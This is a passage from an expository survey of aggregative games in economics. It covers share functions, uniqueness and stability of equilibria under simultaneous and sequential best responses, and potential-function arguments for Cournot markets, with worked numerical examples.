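Strong concavity excludes some of the best-known aggregative games. Cornes and Hartley point out that it rules out contests, Cournot markets with constant-elasticity demand, and the usual models of an open-access resource, because actions in these games are complements when the rivals' total is low.

In a contest, let player $i$ value the prize at $V_i$. Solving her first-order condition gives

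$$R_i(Q) = Q - \frac{Q^2}{V_i}.$$

This function rises until $Q$ reaches half of $V_i$, then falls to zero at $V_i$. Its slope is close to 1 near $Q = 0$, so with two players the slopes there add up to almost 2. The simple argument does not apply, because it requires the sum of the players' functions always to rise more slowly than $Q$.

Cornes and Hartley divide each backward response by the total, which gives the player's share $s_i(Q) = R_i(Q)/Q$. In equilibrium the shares must add up to 1. If every share falls as the total rises, this can happen at only one total. In the contest the share is

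$$s_i(Q) = 1 - \frac{Q}{V_i},$$

which is a falling straight line. If two players value the prize at 100 and 50, their shares add up to 1 at $Q = 33.3$. The first player has a share of two thirds and spends 22.2, while the second spends 11.1. A third player who values the prize at 30 would spend nothing, because her share reaches zero at a total of 30. Division by $Q$ also removes a false solution. The summed equation for the $R_i$ holds at $Q = 0$, which is not an equilibrium of the contest.

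Falling shares are closely related to the slope condition. A share falls when $R_i' < R_i/Q$. Adding this up over all players at an equilibrium gives

$$\sum_i R_i' < \sum_i \frac{R_i}{Q} = 1.$$

The slopes may thus add up to more than 1 elsewhere, as they do in the contest, but never at an equilibrium. For ordinary best responses, the condition is $b_i < x_i/Q_{-i}$. It allows complements, because a player's best response may rise when the rivals' total rises by one per cent, but it must rise by less than one per cent.

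Cornes and Hartley state all this without derivatives. They call a player regular if her best responses to any total of her rivals' strategies form an interval, each overall total is consistent with at most one strategy of hers, and each positive share is consistent with at most one overall total. They prove that a player has a share function that falls wherever it is positive if and only if she is regular. A game among regular players has at most one equilibrium in which anybody is active. Such an equilibrium exists if the shares add up to at least 1 at some total, because they shrink towards zero as the total grows.

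The conditions are also close to the weakest that can be imposed on each player separately. Cornes and Hartley find that these conditions can be relaxed slightly, but that any further relaxation allows games with several equilibria. Weaker conditions can still suffice if the players' payoffs are related, for instance if all players are identical.

### The Selten–Szidarovszky technique

Ferenc Szidarovszky used the same reduction in his papers on Cournot oligopoly, and specialists now call it the Selten–Szidarovszky technique. They distinguish two variants. The Selten variant derives the backward responses from the best responses. It requires neither smooth payoffs nor strategies that fill an interval, so it can handle best responses that jump, as Novshek's 1985 existence proof for Cournot markets does. The Szidarovszky variant starts from the marginal payoff $D_i$. These labels came later,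 and Selten himself obtained his backward responses from first-order conditions.

Szidarovszky's variant is convenient when payoffs are smooth, but a zero marginal payoff can also occur at a minimum. Von Mouche and co-authors have worked out conditions that rule this out and can be checked by differentiation. At any positive total where $D_i = 0$, they require

$$D_{i,x} < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i\,D_{i,x} + Q\,D_{i,Q} < 0,$$

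the second only for a positive $x_i$. The first inequality ensures that each total is consistent with only one strategy. The second is the falling-share condition again, since $R_i' = -D_{i,Q}/D_{i,x}$. A third requirement is that a player who would do nothing at some total would also do nothing at any larger one. Together these conditions allow at most one equilibrium, and they leave room for payoffs that jump at zero.

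Whether an equilibrium exists then depends in some games on the shares at very small totals. Consider Cournot firms with a marginal cost of 1 and a price of $Q^{-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that buyers respond less to the price. The share of each firm is

$$s_i(Q) = \frac{1 - Q^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Each firm's share approaches $1/\alpha$ as $Q$ goes to zero. With $\alpha = 3$, the shares of three firms sum to less than 1 at every positive total, so there is no equilibrium. Each firm would keep restricting output to drive up the price. With four firms, the shares sum to 1 when $Q^3 = \tfrac14$, which gives a total output of 0.63 and a price of 4.

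### Calculating an equilibrium and reaching one

It may seem natural to solve the summed equation by iteration, putting each new sum back in as the next total. This is a different process from best-response play, and it can fail where best responses converge. For the two firms without costs, the rule is

$$Q^{t+1} = 24 - 2Q^t.$$

Starting from 8.1, the total goes to 7.8, 8.4, 7.2, 9.6 and 4.8, and each deviation from the equilibrium of 8 is twice the one before. The iteration breaks down at 4.8 because the formula gives each firm an output of 7.2, which is more than the total. If the firms instead play simultaneous best responses, starting at 4.05 each, their total goes from 8.1 to 7.95, 8.025 and 7.9875.

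The two processes differ because the backward response is a best response to an output that the rivals may not be producing. When the total is 8.1, $R_i$ is 3.9, which is the best response to a rival output of 4.2. But the rival produces 4.05, and the best response to that is 3.975. With $n$ firms in the linear market, each iteration of the summed equation multiplies the total's deviation from equilibrium by $-n$, while each step of the simultaneous process multiplies it by $-(n-1)/2$.

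Someone who knows all the backward responses can solve the equation safely by bisection. For the two firms, the solution lies between 6 and 12. At the midpoint, 9, the backward responses add up to 6, so the solution must be lower. At 7.5 they add up to 9, so it must be higher. Twenty such steps locate the total to within 0.00001, and the number of steps does not depend on the number of firms. This is an outsider's calculation, though, and doesn't describe what the firms do.

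The backward responses do say something about best-response play, because they can show that an equilibrium is unstable. Under the simultaneous process, a pattern of deviations that grows by a factor $\lambda$ each period satisfies $\lambda e_i = b_i(E - e_i)$, where $E$ is again the sum of the deviations. If $E$ is not zero, solving for each $e_i$ and adding up gives

$$1 = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\lambda + b_i}.$$

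At $\lambda = 1$ the right-hand side is the sum of the slopes of the backward responses. If this sum is above 1, the right-hand side must equal 1 at some $\lambda$ above 1, because it goes to zero as $\lambda$ increases. The pattern of deviations for that $\lambda$ grows. Smaller steps do not make the equilibrium stable, since $1 - s + s\lambda$ is also above 1, and the equilibrium is unstable in continuous time too.

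A sum below 1 does not guarantee stability under the simultaneous process, since the sum is $-4$ for the four Cournot firms that diverge. The condition comes closer to being enough in continuous time, where Cornes and Hartley show that the equilibrium of a symmetric game among regular players with smooth payoffs is locally stable. With identical players, $x_i/Q_{-i}$ equals $1/(n-1)$ in equilibrium, so falling shares keep the slope $b_i$ below $1/(n-1)$. Requiring one strategy per total keeps $b_i$ above $-1$, apart from borderline cases. The equilibrium is locally stable under continuous adjustment when $b_i$ lies between these two limits.

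## 1966 to 2016: exact conditions for simultaneous best responses

The slopes of the backward responses can be used to prove that an equilibrium is unstable, but not that it is stable under the simultaneous process. Economists therefore looked at the absolute values of the best-response slopes and first found sufficient conditions for stability. When all slopes have the same sign, there is also a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

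### Adding up slopes

Hefti credits early work, such as Josef Hadar's 1966 paper on oligopoly with differentiated products, with two simple conditions. For the first, suppose that no player is more than one unit away from her equilibrium strategy. The rivals' total that player $i$ faces is then off by at most $n-1$ units, so her next strategy is off by at most $(n-1)|b_i|$. If

$$(n-1)\,|b_i| < 1 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

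the largest deviation shrinks every period and the equilibrium is locally stable. The left-hand side is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of the slope matrix.

The second condition uses the columns. If player $j$ deviates by one unit, the other players together move by at most the sum of their absolute slopes. If this sum is below 1 for every $j$, the sum of all players' absolute deviations shrinks every period. In an aggregative game, this condition is weaker than the first because it allows one player to respond strongly if the others respond little.

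Early papers often used diagonal dominance instead, which is equivalent to the row condition when strategies are one-dimensional. Diagonal dominance requires a player's own strategy to affect her marginal payoff more than all the other players' strategies do together. In the linear Cournot market with constant marginal costs, one more unit of a firm's own output lowers its marginal profit by 2, and one more unit from a rival lowers it by 1. The condition is therefore $2 > n-1$, which only a duopoly satisfies.

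In 1980, Daniel Gabay and Hervé Moulin used diagonal dominance to study convergence in games with any number of players. They let strategies take any non-negative value and considered damped versions of both the simultaneous and the sequential process, according to *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2018).

Such results hold because best responses form a contraction, meaning that they bring any two lists of strategies closer together. Suppose that every row sum is at most $q < 1$ everywhere in the game. If play starts from two different points, the largest difference between the two paths is multiplied by at most $q$ each period. There can't be two equilibria, because play starting at each would stay there and the difference would not shrink. The lower limit of zero doesn't affect this argument, since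 replacing negative values by zero never increases a difference. With steps of size $s$, this bound becomes $1 - s(1-q)$, which is also below 1.

*On the Tikhonov well-posedness of concave games and Cournot oligopoly games* also shows that, under the same assumptions, any approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a very small amount by switching strategies, must be close to the exact equilibrium.

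### Deleting dominated strategies

Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and Cournot stability*, connected the simultaneous process with the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, which players can work through before anyone moves. A strategy is dominated if another strategy earns more whatever the rivals do. A rational player never uses a dominated strategy. If her rivals know this, they can ignore those strategies, and some of their own may then become dominated. A game is dominance solvable if repeated deletion leaves each player with only one strategy.

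If the two firms without costs in the market with a price of $12 - Q$ can each produce at most the monopoly output of 6, producing 3 earns more than producing any smaller amount, whatever the rival does. Both firms can therefore rule out outputs below 3. Against a rival that produces at least 3, any output above 4.5 is dominated by 4.5. The next rounds rule out outputs below 3.75 and above 4.125. These limits are the outputs the firms pass through when they play simultaneous best responses starting from zero, and they converge to the equilibrium output of 4.

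With three firms, no output between 0 and 6 can be deleted, because each is a best response to some total output of the two rivals, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 12. The three firms' outputs can also oscillate forever when all three best-respond simultaneously.

Near an equilibrium, let $w_i$ be the width of the range of strategies that player $i$ might still use. After one round of deletion, the new width is

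$$w_i^{t+1} = |b_i| \sum_{j \neq i} w_j^t.$$

The sign of the slope has no effect, because the range of best responses to a given range of rivals' totals is equally wide whether the slope is positive or negative. Moulin's criterion, as Hefti reports it, follows from this equation. The game is dominance solvable near the equilibrium if the matrix of the slopes' absolute values has a spectral radius below 1, and it is not if the spectral radius is above 1. Taking absolute values can raise the spectral radius but never lower it, so dominance solvability implies stability under the simultaneous process. If all slopes have the same sign, the two properties coincide.

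This connection also has global versions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that a game with strategic complements is dominance solvable if and only if it has a unique Nash equilibrium. For strategic substitutes, *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) replaces this condition with the requirement that only one list of strategies returns to itself after two rounds of simultaneous best responses. This requirement is stricter because it excludes two-period cycles as well as second equilibria. The market with three firms fails it because of its cycles.

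*On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Models* (1995) considers markets in which demand and the set of firms are both copied many times. Such a market is dominance solvable if and only if the competitive equilibrium is globally stable under the cobweb process, in which producers choose output expecting last period's price to continue. In the linear market, this matches the earlier condition for an industry split into $n$ equal firms, $n(1-m) < 3$, where $m$ is the rise in the industry's marginal cost per unit of total output. The cobweb process multiplies the price's deviation from equilibrium by $-1/m$ each period, so it converges if $m$ is above 1. If $m$ is below 1, it diverges, and simultaneous best responses also diverge once there are enough firms.

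### An exact test when only the total matters

Row and column sums ignore much of the structure of an aggregative game. As the previous section showed, a pattern of deviations that changes by a nonzero factor $\lambda$ each period under the simultaneous process satisfies the following equation, unless the deviations add up to zero:

$$\sum_j \frac{b_j}{\lambda + b_j} = 1.$$

If the deviations add up to zero, the deviations of each player's rivals sum to the opposite of her own, so $\lambda$ must equal $-b_i$ for every player $i$ who deviates. This requires at least two players with the same slope, because one player's nonzero deviation cannot add up to zero on its own. Every nonzero eigenvalue of the slope matrix therefore either solves the equation or equals $-b_j$ for some player $j$.

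Suppose first that no slope is negative and at least two are positive. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the left-hand side of the equation falls steadily, so only one positive $\lambda$ solves it. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries is itself an eigenvalue, so it must be this $\lambda$. It is below 1 exactly when the left-hand side is already below 1 at $\lambda = 1$. If all the slopes are negative instead, every eigenvalue changes sign but keeps its absolute value. Hefti's test for both cases is

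$$\sum_j \frac{|b_j|}{1 + |b_j|} < 1.$$

When all slopes have the same sign, the equilibrium is stable if the sum is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. With mixed signs, a sum below 1 still guarantees stability, because mixing signs can only reduce the spectral radius.

A Cournot firm with linear demand and constant marginal cost has a best-response slope of $-\tfrac12$ and adds $\tfrac13$ to the sum. With $n$ such firms, the test is $n/3 < 1$, which is Theocharis's result. If marginal cost rises by $d$ per unit of output, each firm adds $1/(3+d)$, and the test becomes $n < 3 + d$, as before.

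The test is more useful when firms differ. In the market with a price of $12 - Q$, let two large firms have no costs, and let each small firm have a marginal cost of 5 times its output. The best-response slopes are $-\tfrac12$ for a large firm and $-\tfrac17$ for a small one, so each large firm adds $\tfrac13$ to the sum and each small firm adds $\tfrac18$. With two small firms, the large firms produce 3.6 each in equilibrium and the small ones 0.6 each. The sum is $\tfrac{11}{12}$, so the equilibrium is stable, although the row and column conditions both fail. A third small firm raises the sum to $\tfrac{25}{24}$, and the process diverges.

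Convergence can be slow. With two large and two small firms, a deviation takes about 38 periods to shrink to one per cent of its original size, compared with 7 in the duopoly without costs.

In a game with slopes of mixed signs, an equilibrium can fail the test and still be stable. Hefti gives the example of three players with slopes $-\tfrac34$, $-\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac12$. If all three start one unit above equilibrium, their deviations become $(-1.5, -1.5, 1)$, then $(0.375, 0.375, -1.5)$, then $(0.84, 0.84, 0.375)$. The largest deviation grows at first, but play spirals in to equilibrium because the third player often deviates in the opposite direction from the other two. Repeated deletion does not narrow down the strategies here, since the matrix of absolute slopes has a spectral radius of 1.32.

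| Game | Largest row sum | Largest column sum | Sum in the exact test | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Cournot firms without costs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Three Cournot firms without costs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two large and two small firms | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Two large and three small firms | 2 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Slopes of −3/4, −3/4 and 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.19 | 0.87 |

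At a symmetric equilibrium, where all players have the same slope, the row, column and exact tests all reduce to $|b| < 1/(n-1)$.

The test also gives global stability if it holds for each player's steepest slope anywhere in the game. Hefti remarks that few applications satisfy this requirement. Contests do not, because a player's best response rises very steeply when her rivals spend almost nothing. With a prize of 100, its slope is already 4 when the rivals spend 1.

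### When uniqueness guarantees stability

Hefti asks when uniqueness and stability of equilibrium coincide. His theorem assumes smooth payoffs, best responses that always lie strictly inside the players' strategy intervals, and regular equilibria, which persist when the payoffs change slightly.

The result for complements is strong. If no player's slope is negative at any equilibrium, the following statements are equivalent:

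- The game has a unique equilibrium.
- Every equilibrium is locally stable under the simultaneous process.
- Every equilibrium is locally stable in continuous time.
- The game is dominance solvable near every equilibrium.

*On the relationship between uniqueness and stability* (Hefti, 2016), the journal version of the work, also concludes that with complements a unique equilibrium always satisfies the stability conditions of every process studied.

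When all slopes are positive, the sum $\sum b_j/(1+b_j)$ determines whether the equilibrium is unique and also appears in the exact stability test.

For example, let three people each choose an effort between 0 and 1. If the average effort of the other two is $z$, a person's best response is $0.1 + 0.8\,(3z^2 - 2z^3)$. There are three equilibria, with efforts of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. At the middle equilibrium, each best response has a slope of 0.6 with respect to the rivals' total, and the sum is 1.125, so the equilibrium is unstable. At the outer two, the slope is 0.3 and the sum is 0.69, so both are stable. If everybody starts slightly above 0.5, effort rises towards 0.85.

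Complements alone do not ensure this equivalence in games that are not aggregative. Hefti constructs a slope matrix for four players in which players 1 and 2 strongly reinforce each other, as do players 3 and 4, and the matrix has two eigenvalues above 1. The condition for uniqueness depends on the sign of the product of all the terms $1 - \lambda$. The two eigenvalues above 1 give two negative terms, whose product is positive, so the condition holds although the equilibrium is unstable. This cannot happen in an aggregative game with complements, because only one eigenvalue is positive.

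With substitutes whose slopes lie between $-1$ and 0, the equilibrium is always unique and always stable in continuous time, so the two properties are trivially equivalent. But uniqueness does not guarantee stability under the simultaneous process. For the four Cournot firms, the sum in the test for that process is $\tfrac43$, which is too large for stability.

Complements and substitutes lose stability in different ways. An eigenvalue above 1 makes play drift away from the equilibrium in one direction, while an eigenvalue below $-1$ makes play overshoot it by more and more. With complements, the dominant eigenvalue is positive, so only the first kind of instability can occur, and it implies that other equilibria exist. With substitutes whose slopes are above $-1$, only the second kind can occur, and it can occur even if the equilibrium is unique. The second kind disappears in continuous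 time because play does not overshoot.

Two-player games are an exception. Their eigenvalues are the two square roots of $b_1 b_2$, and the equilibrium is stable under the simultaneous process if $|b_1 b_2| < 1$. Uniqueness requires $b_1 b_2 < 1$ at every equilibrium. When the slopes have the same sign, their product is positive, so the two conditions agree, even if the slopes are below $-1$. A unique regular equilibrium of a duopoly with falling best responses is therefore locally stable if it lies inside the firms' intervals. When the slopes have opposite signs, the equilibrium is always unique but may be unstable. In the two-player contest with valuations of 100 and 50, the equilibrium slopes are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac14$, so $|b_1 b_2| = \tfrac18$ and the equilibrium is stable.

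With more players, mixed signs can also make stability depend on how quickly each player adjusts. In one of Hefti's examples, three players have slopes of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and a fourth has a slope of $-\tfrac13$. The sum $\sum b_j/(1+b_j)$ is 0.76, and the equilibrium is stable when players adjust continuously in proportion to their marginal payoffs. It becomes unstable if the fourth player adjusts a hundred times more slowly. The sum for the first three players alone is 1.26, so they move away from equilibrium before the fourth adjusts enough to stop them.

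The standard contest violates the assumption about endpoints because players can spend nothing, so Hefti suggests requiring a tiny minimum expenditure. For Cournot markets, Gérard Gaudet and Stephen Salant proved in 1991 that there is at most one equilibrium if the sum of $b_j/(1+b_j)$ over the active firms is below 1 at every equilibrium. Their theorem allows firms that produce nothing. Without regularity, the condition is not necessary. Von Mouche and Quartieri construct a duopoly with a unique equilibrium at which the sum is exactly 1.

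Stability also affects how an equilibrium responds to changes in the game. Suppose that higher costs reduce the first duopolist's best response by one unit at every output of its rival. Its equilibrium output then changes by $-1/(1 - b_1 b_2)$. If the slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both $-1.5$, this is an increase of 0.8 units, so higher costs would raise the firm's equilibrium output. But $b_1 b_2$ is 2.25, so the equilibrium is unstable and play would not settle at the higher output. As Hefti points out, such perverse reactions cannot occur at a stable equilibrium of a duopoly.

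### Players who ignore their own effect on the total

Someone in a large group may treat the total as given, although her own choice is part of it. Hefti calls this aggregate-taking behaviour and attributes it to limited information or perception. Player $i$ then chooses the strategy $A_i(Q)$ that maximises $u_i(x_i, Q)$ at a fixed $Q$. If everybody responds to last period's total, the new total depends only on the old one:

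$$Q^{t+1} = \sum_i A_i(Q^t).$$

With $a_i$ as the slope of $A_i$, the equilibrium is locally stable if $\left|\sum_i a_i\right| < 1$. In continuous time with equal adjustment speeds, a sum below 1 is enough. If the sum is below 1 at every equilibrium, the equilibrium is also unique. The slopes may have different signs because only their sum matters.

When players take the aggregate as given, the equilibrium usually differs from the Nash equilibrium. In a Cournot market, a firm that takes total output as given also takes the price as given, so the simultaneous process becomes the cobweb process. Suppose four firms each have a marginal cost of twice their output and the price is $12 - Q$. Firms playing best responses converge to an output of 1.71 each. Price-taking firms have an equilibrium at 2 units each, but any deviation of total output from equilibrium doubles and changes sign each period.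 For $n$ firms facing the same demand, with marginal cost rising by $d$ per unit, price-taking converges only if $n < d$, compared with $n < 3 + d$ for best responses.

The processes differ in two ways. An aggregate-taking player reacts to her own previous strategy as well as to the others', which tends to destabilise play. The slopes of the responses also differ. A Cournot firm changes its output less than a price-taker would, because it knows that its own output will lower the price. With complements, a player responds more strongly than an aggregate-taker if she knows that her own effort will raise the return to effort.

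In symmetric games with linear responses, Hefti finds that the difference in slopes determines which process is more stable. With substitutes, best responses converge whenever aggregate-taking does. With complements, aggregate-taking converges whenever best responses do. For example, if the payoff is $Q x_i - \tfrac{c}{2} x_i^2$, best responses converge if $n + 1 < c$, and aggregate-taking converges if $n < c$.

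### One player who looks a step ahead

A player might also predict her rivals' next moves. If all players calculate everybody's next best responses and then respond to those, play follows the same simultaneous process two rounds at a time, so an unstable equilibrium remains unstable.

The outcome changes if only player 1 looks ahead and the others respond to last period's play. Take a symmetric equilibrium with $N$ players, each with a best-response slope of $b$, and let $F$ be the combined deviation of the other $N-1$ players. Player 1 predicts their moves correctly, so her own deviation is $bF$. Each of the others responds to player 1 and to the remaining $N-2$ players, which gives

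$$F^{t+1} = \big[\,b(N-2) + b^2(N-1)\,\big]\,F^t.$$

Differences among the other players are multiplied by $-b$ each period. For up to six players, the equilibrium is stable exactly when $b$ lies between $-1$ and $1/(N-1)$, the same range as in continuous time. Without anticipation, the lower limit is $-1/(N-1)$.

For the four Cournot firms with a slope of $-\tfrac12$, the factor is $-\tfrac14$, so one firm with foresight is enough to stabilise a market that diverges under ordinary simultaneous play. Suppose again that all four start at 2.5 instead of the equilibrium output of 2.4. Three firms cut back to 2.25. The fourth foresees this and produces 2.625, so total output falls by less than it would if all four cut back. In the next period, the three firms produce 2.44 and the fourth 2.34, and outputs soon settle at the equilibrium.

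The effect weakens as the number of players grows. With seven players, the factor is below $-1$ for slopes between $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac13$. For seven Cournot firms it is exactly $-1$, so their oscillations do not die out. Hefti also examined several other patterns of uneven foresight and found none that made play less stable than ordinary best responses.

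## 1985 to 2006: best responses one player at a time

The slope conditions in the previous section apply when all players move at once. Cournot's two proprietors moved in turn, and taking turns removes much of the instability for any number of players. Economists discovered how general this is while trying to prove that equilibria exist.

### Novshek lowers the total until the outputs fit

Selten's existence argument works if every backward response is continuous, but fixed costs can violate this condition. In the market with a price of $12 - Q$, suppose a firm pays a fixed cost of 4 if it produces anything. Its best positive output is $(12 - Q_{-i})/2$, which earns the square of that amount before the fixed cost. The firm produces when its rivals' total is below 8, is indifferent between producing 2 and nothing when that total is 8, and produces nothing when it is above 8. The firm can therefore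 be active at any total output up to 10, including its own, and idle at any total output of 8 or more, so its backward response has two values between 8 and 10.

Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, proved that an equilibrium exists anyway if each firm's marginal revenue falls as its rivals produce more. The condition on the price function is

$$P'(Q) + Q\,P''(Q) \le 0,$$

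which is Hahn's first condition, in a weak form, for every output a firm could have at that total. The firms may differ, and their costs need only not fall as output rises, apart from a technical condition which ensures that a best output exists. Earlier theorems required either identical firms with non-decreasing marginal costs or profit functions without dips.

The proof starts at a total so high that every firm is idle, and then lowers it. In the example with six firms, all stay idle until the total reaches 10, where producing 2 becomes a possible backward response. Novshek's procedure then switches firms to the higher output one at a time, as long as their combined output does not exceed the total. After five switches, combined output is 10, so five active firms and one idle firm form an equilibrium. With only three firms, combined output is just 6 after all have switched, so the total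 has to fall further. The firms' outputs grow as it falls, until their sum equals the total at 9.

This works because a falling best response can jump only downwards. The working-paper version, Novshek (1984), gives an example with no equilibrium, in which a best response jumps upwards. Two firms have constant marginal costs of about 1.10 and 0.95. As total output rises, the price falls steadily to 1.01, stays almost flat for the next four units, and then collapses. Alone in the market, the lower-cost firm produces 0.52 at a high price. The other firm responds with 0.19. The lower-cost firm now does better by producing 5.08 units at a price of 1, which is below its rival's cost. The rival stops producing, the lower-cost firm cuts back to 0.52, and the cycle starts again.

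### Why the sum matters

The existence of an equilibrium was easier to prove for strategic complements. A theorem by Alfred Tarski guarantees one, under mild assumptions, whenever all best responses rise, even if payoffs do not depend on a sum. The same is not true when all responses fall, and Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, gives a counterexample with three players who are each either active or idle. Player 1 is active exactly when player 3 is idle, player 2 exactly when player 1 is idle, and player 3 exactly when player 2 is idle. If player 1 is active, then player 2 must be idle and player 3 active, which means player 1 must be idle. In this example player 3 responds to player 2 but player 2 ignores player 3, which cannot happen if everybody responds to the same kind of sum.

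In 1994 Nikolai Kukushkin turned Novshek's argument into a fixed-point theorem for responses that decrease as a sum increases. His version also covers discrete strategies. He later wrote that one may doubt whether Novshek's text contains a proof in the strict sense, but that "the mysterious beauty of the construction is above such trifles".

Ten years later, in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*, Kukushkin (2004) used the construction to prove a stronger result. He considers games with finitely many one-dimensional strategies, in which each player is affected only by the sum of the others' choices and one of three single-crossing conditions holds. For substitutes, the condition is that if a higher strategy is at least as good as a lower one against some total of the rivals' choices, it is strictly better against any smaller total. Players switch to a best response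 one at a time, and only if they are not already playing one. He proved that every such path reaches an equilibrium, whatever the order of moves.

A finite game has finitely many combinations of strategies, so a path that never returns to a combination it has left must stop. It can stop only where every player is already playing a best response, which is an equilibrium. Showing that no path repeats is therefore enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. In earlier work, economists first proved that an equilibrium exists and then asked whether play would reach it.

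Suppose, for example, that three firms without fixed costs face the price $12 - Q$ and can produce only whole units. Starting from zero, firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. Firm 3's rivals now produce 9 in total, so it earns 2 with either one unit or two. If it chooses one, firm 1 then cuts back to 4, firm 2 has no reason to move, and firm 3 raises its output to 2 to earn more. Play stops at $(4, 3, 2)$ after five moves. Another equilibrium is $(3,3,3)$.

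### A function that rises with every move

A second proof is clearer because it provides a measure of progress. It goes back to Huang's 2002 doctoral thesis at Stony Brook, which concerned a different learning process. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2002), also at Stony Brook, adapted the idea to games with aggregation in *Strategic Substitutes and Potential Games*. The journal version appeared in 2006.

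Suppose that every best response is continuous and strictly falling. Each strategy $x_i$ that player $i$ might use is then the best response to exactly one rivals' total, which is the inverse $B_i^{-1}(x_i)$. Define

$$P(x) = \sum_i \int_0^{x_i} B_i^{-1}(t)\,dt \;-\; \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j.$$

If only player $i$ moves, $P$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = B_i^{-1}(x_i) - Q_{-i}.$$

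The first term is the rivals' total to which $x_i$ would be the best response, and the second is their actual total. If $x_i$ is too low, the first term is larger than the second, so $P$ rises as $x_i$ increases; if $x_i$ is too high, $P$ rises as $x_i$ decreases. With the rivals' strategies fixed, $P$ is therefore highest at $x_i = B_i(Q_{-i})$. Since this holds for every player, $P$ is a best-response potential.

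With strictly rising responses both signs change:

$$P(x) = \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \;-\; \sum_i \int_0^{x_i} B_i^{-1}(t)\,dt.$$

The derivative is now $Q_{-i} - B_i^{-1}(x_i)$, which again is positive below the best response and negative above it.

The products $x_i x_j$ require $x_j$ to have the same weight in player $i$'s derivative as $x_i$ has in player $j$'s. The sum is so useful because all these weights are 1 when every player responds to it. In Kukushkin's example without an equilibrium, player 3 gives weight to player 2's strategy, but player 2 gives none to player 3's.

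For firms without costs that face the price $12 - Q$, the inverse response is $12 - 2x_i$, so

$$P(x) = 12\sum_i x_i - \sum_i x_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j.$$

Let three firms start at zero and take turns:

| Firm that moves | New output | Outputs after the move | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | (6, 0, 0) | 36 |
| 2 | 3 | (6, 3, 0) | 45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (6, 3, 1.5) | 47.25 |
| 1 | 3.75 | (3.75, 3, 1.5) | 52.31 |
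| 2 | 3.375 | (3.75, 3.375, 1.5) | 52.45 |
| 3 | 2.4375 | (3.75, 3.375, 2.4375) | 53.33 |

The next three outputs are 3.09, 3.23 and 2.84, and play approaches the equilibrium of 3 units each, where $P$ reaches its maximum of 54. In this market each move raises $P$ by the square of the change in output. $P$ differs from the firms' combined profit, which falls from 36 after the first move to 27 in equilibrium.

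Under the simultaneous process, the same three firms alternate between $(0,0,0)$ and $(6,6,6)$ forever. Each firm's change would raise the potential $P$ if the other two did not move, but the three changes together leave $P$ at zero.

In this linear market, $P$ changes by exactly as much as the moving firm's profit. This need not hold when demand is curved, but the argument only requires that, given the other firms' strategies, the same strategy maximises both the potential and the moving firm's profit.

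Responses that jump or have flat stretches have no ordinary inverse, but the integral can then be read as the area under player $i$'s best-response curve, with the curve cut off at height $x_i$. Kukushkin's 2005 version uses this area, which exists for any falling response, so it covers the whole-unit example and firms with fixed costs.

### When several strategies are equally good

Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, call their function a pseudo-potential because it has a weaker property. Every choice of $x_i$ that maximises a pseudo-potential is a best response, but some best responses may not maximise it. This is enough to show that an equilibrium exists, because no player can raise the function alone where it is highest, so everyone there is playing a best response. The result covers Cournot markets in which firms can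 produce only whole units.

If best responses are unique, there is no difference between the two kinds of potential. If they are not, a player may move to a best response that lowers the pseudo-potential, and play can cycle. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, constructs such a cycle in a game with three players and strategic substitutes:

- Player 1 chooses 4 if the rivals' total is 0 and chooses 0 if it is 6. For any total from 1 to 5, the strategies 1, 2 and 3 are equally good.
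- Player 2 chooses 5 if the rivals' total is at most 2, and otherwise 0.
- Player 3 chooses 1 if the rivals' total is at most 4, and otherwise 0.

From $(3,0,0)$, player 1 moves to 4, player 3 to 1, and player 1 to 1. Player 2 then moves to 5, player 1 to 0, player 3 to 0, player 1 to 3, and player 2 to 0. These eight moves return play to $(3,0,0)$, although each one took a player from a worse strategy to a best response.

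The cycle depends on how player 1 breaks ties. She chooses 1 when her rivals' total is 1 and 3 when it is 5, so her choice rises with their total over this range. If she always chose 2, this would not happen, and the first three moves from $(3,0,0)$ would lead to $(2,0,1)$, an equilibrium. In the whole-unit market above, two neighbouring outputs tie only at a single rivals' total, so no firm can respond to a higher rivals' total by producing more.

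Kukushkin's 2004 theorem rules out cycles, even with these ties, when the payoff tables are the same but the game is one of complements, in which a larger total from rivals encourages each player to do more. In 2005 he knew of no setting in which best responses behave better with substitutes than with complements, nor of any formal reason why none should exist.

### Who must get a turn, and for how long

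With a continuum of strategies, a path can go on forever, so the absence of cycles does not prove convergence. The potential still helps, because its gains have a minimum size. If no best response is steeper than $\beta$ in absolute value, a move of length $m$ raises $P$ by at least

$$\frac{m^2}{2\beta}.$$

With bounded strategies, $P$ cannot rise without limit, so only finitely many moves can be longer than any given length. If also no player waits more than some fixed number of moves for a turn, every player's distance from her best response shrinks to zero, and play comes arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria.

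For strategic substitutes, suppose responses are continuous, with slopes strictly between $-1$ and 0 wherever players are active. Selten's method showed that the equilibrium is then unique, and the result above implies that it is also globally stable under the sequential process for any number of players. In the linear market, Cournot's process therefore converges for any number of firms.

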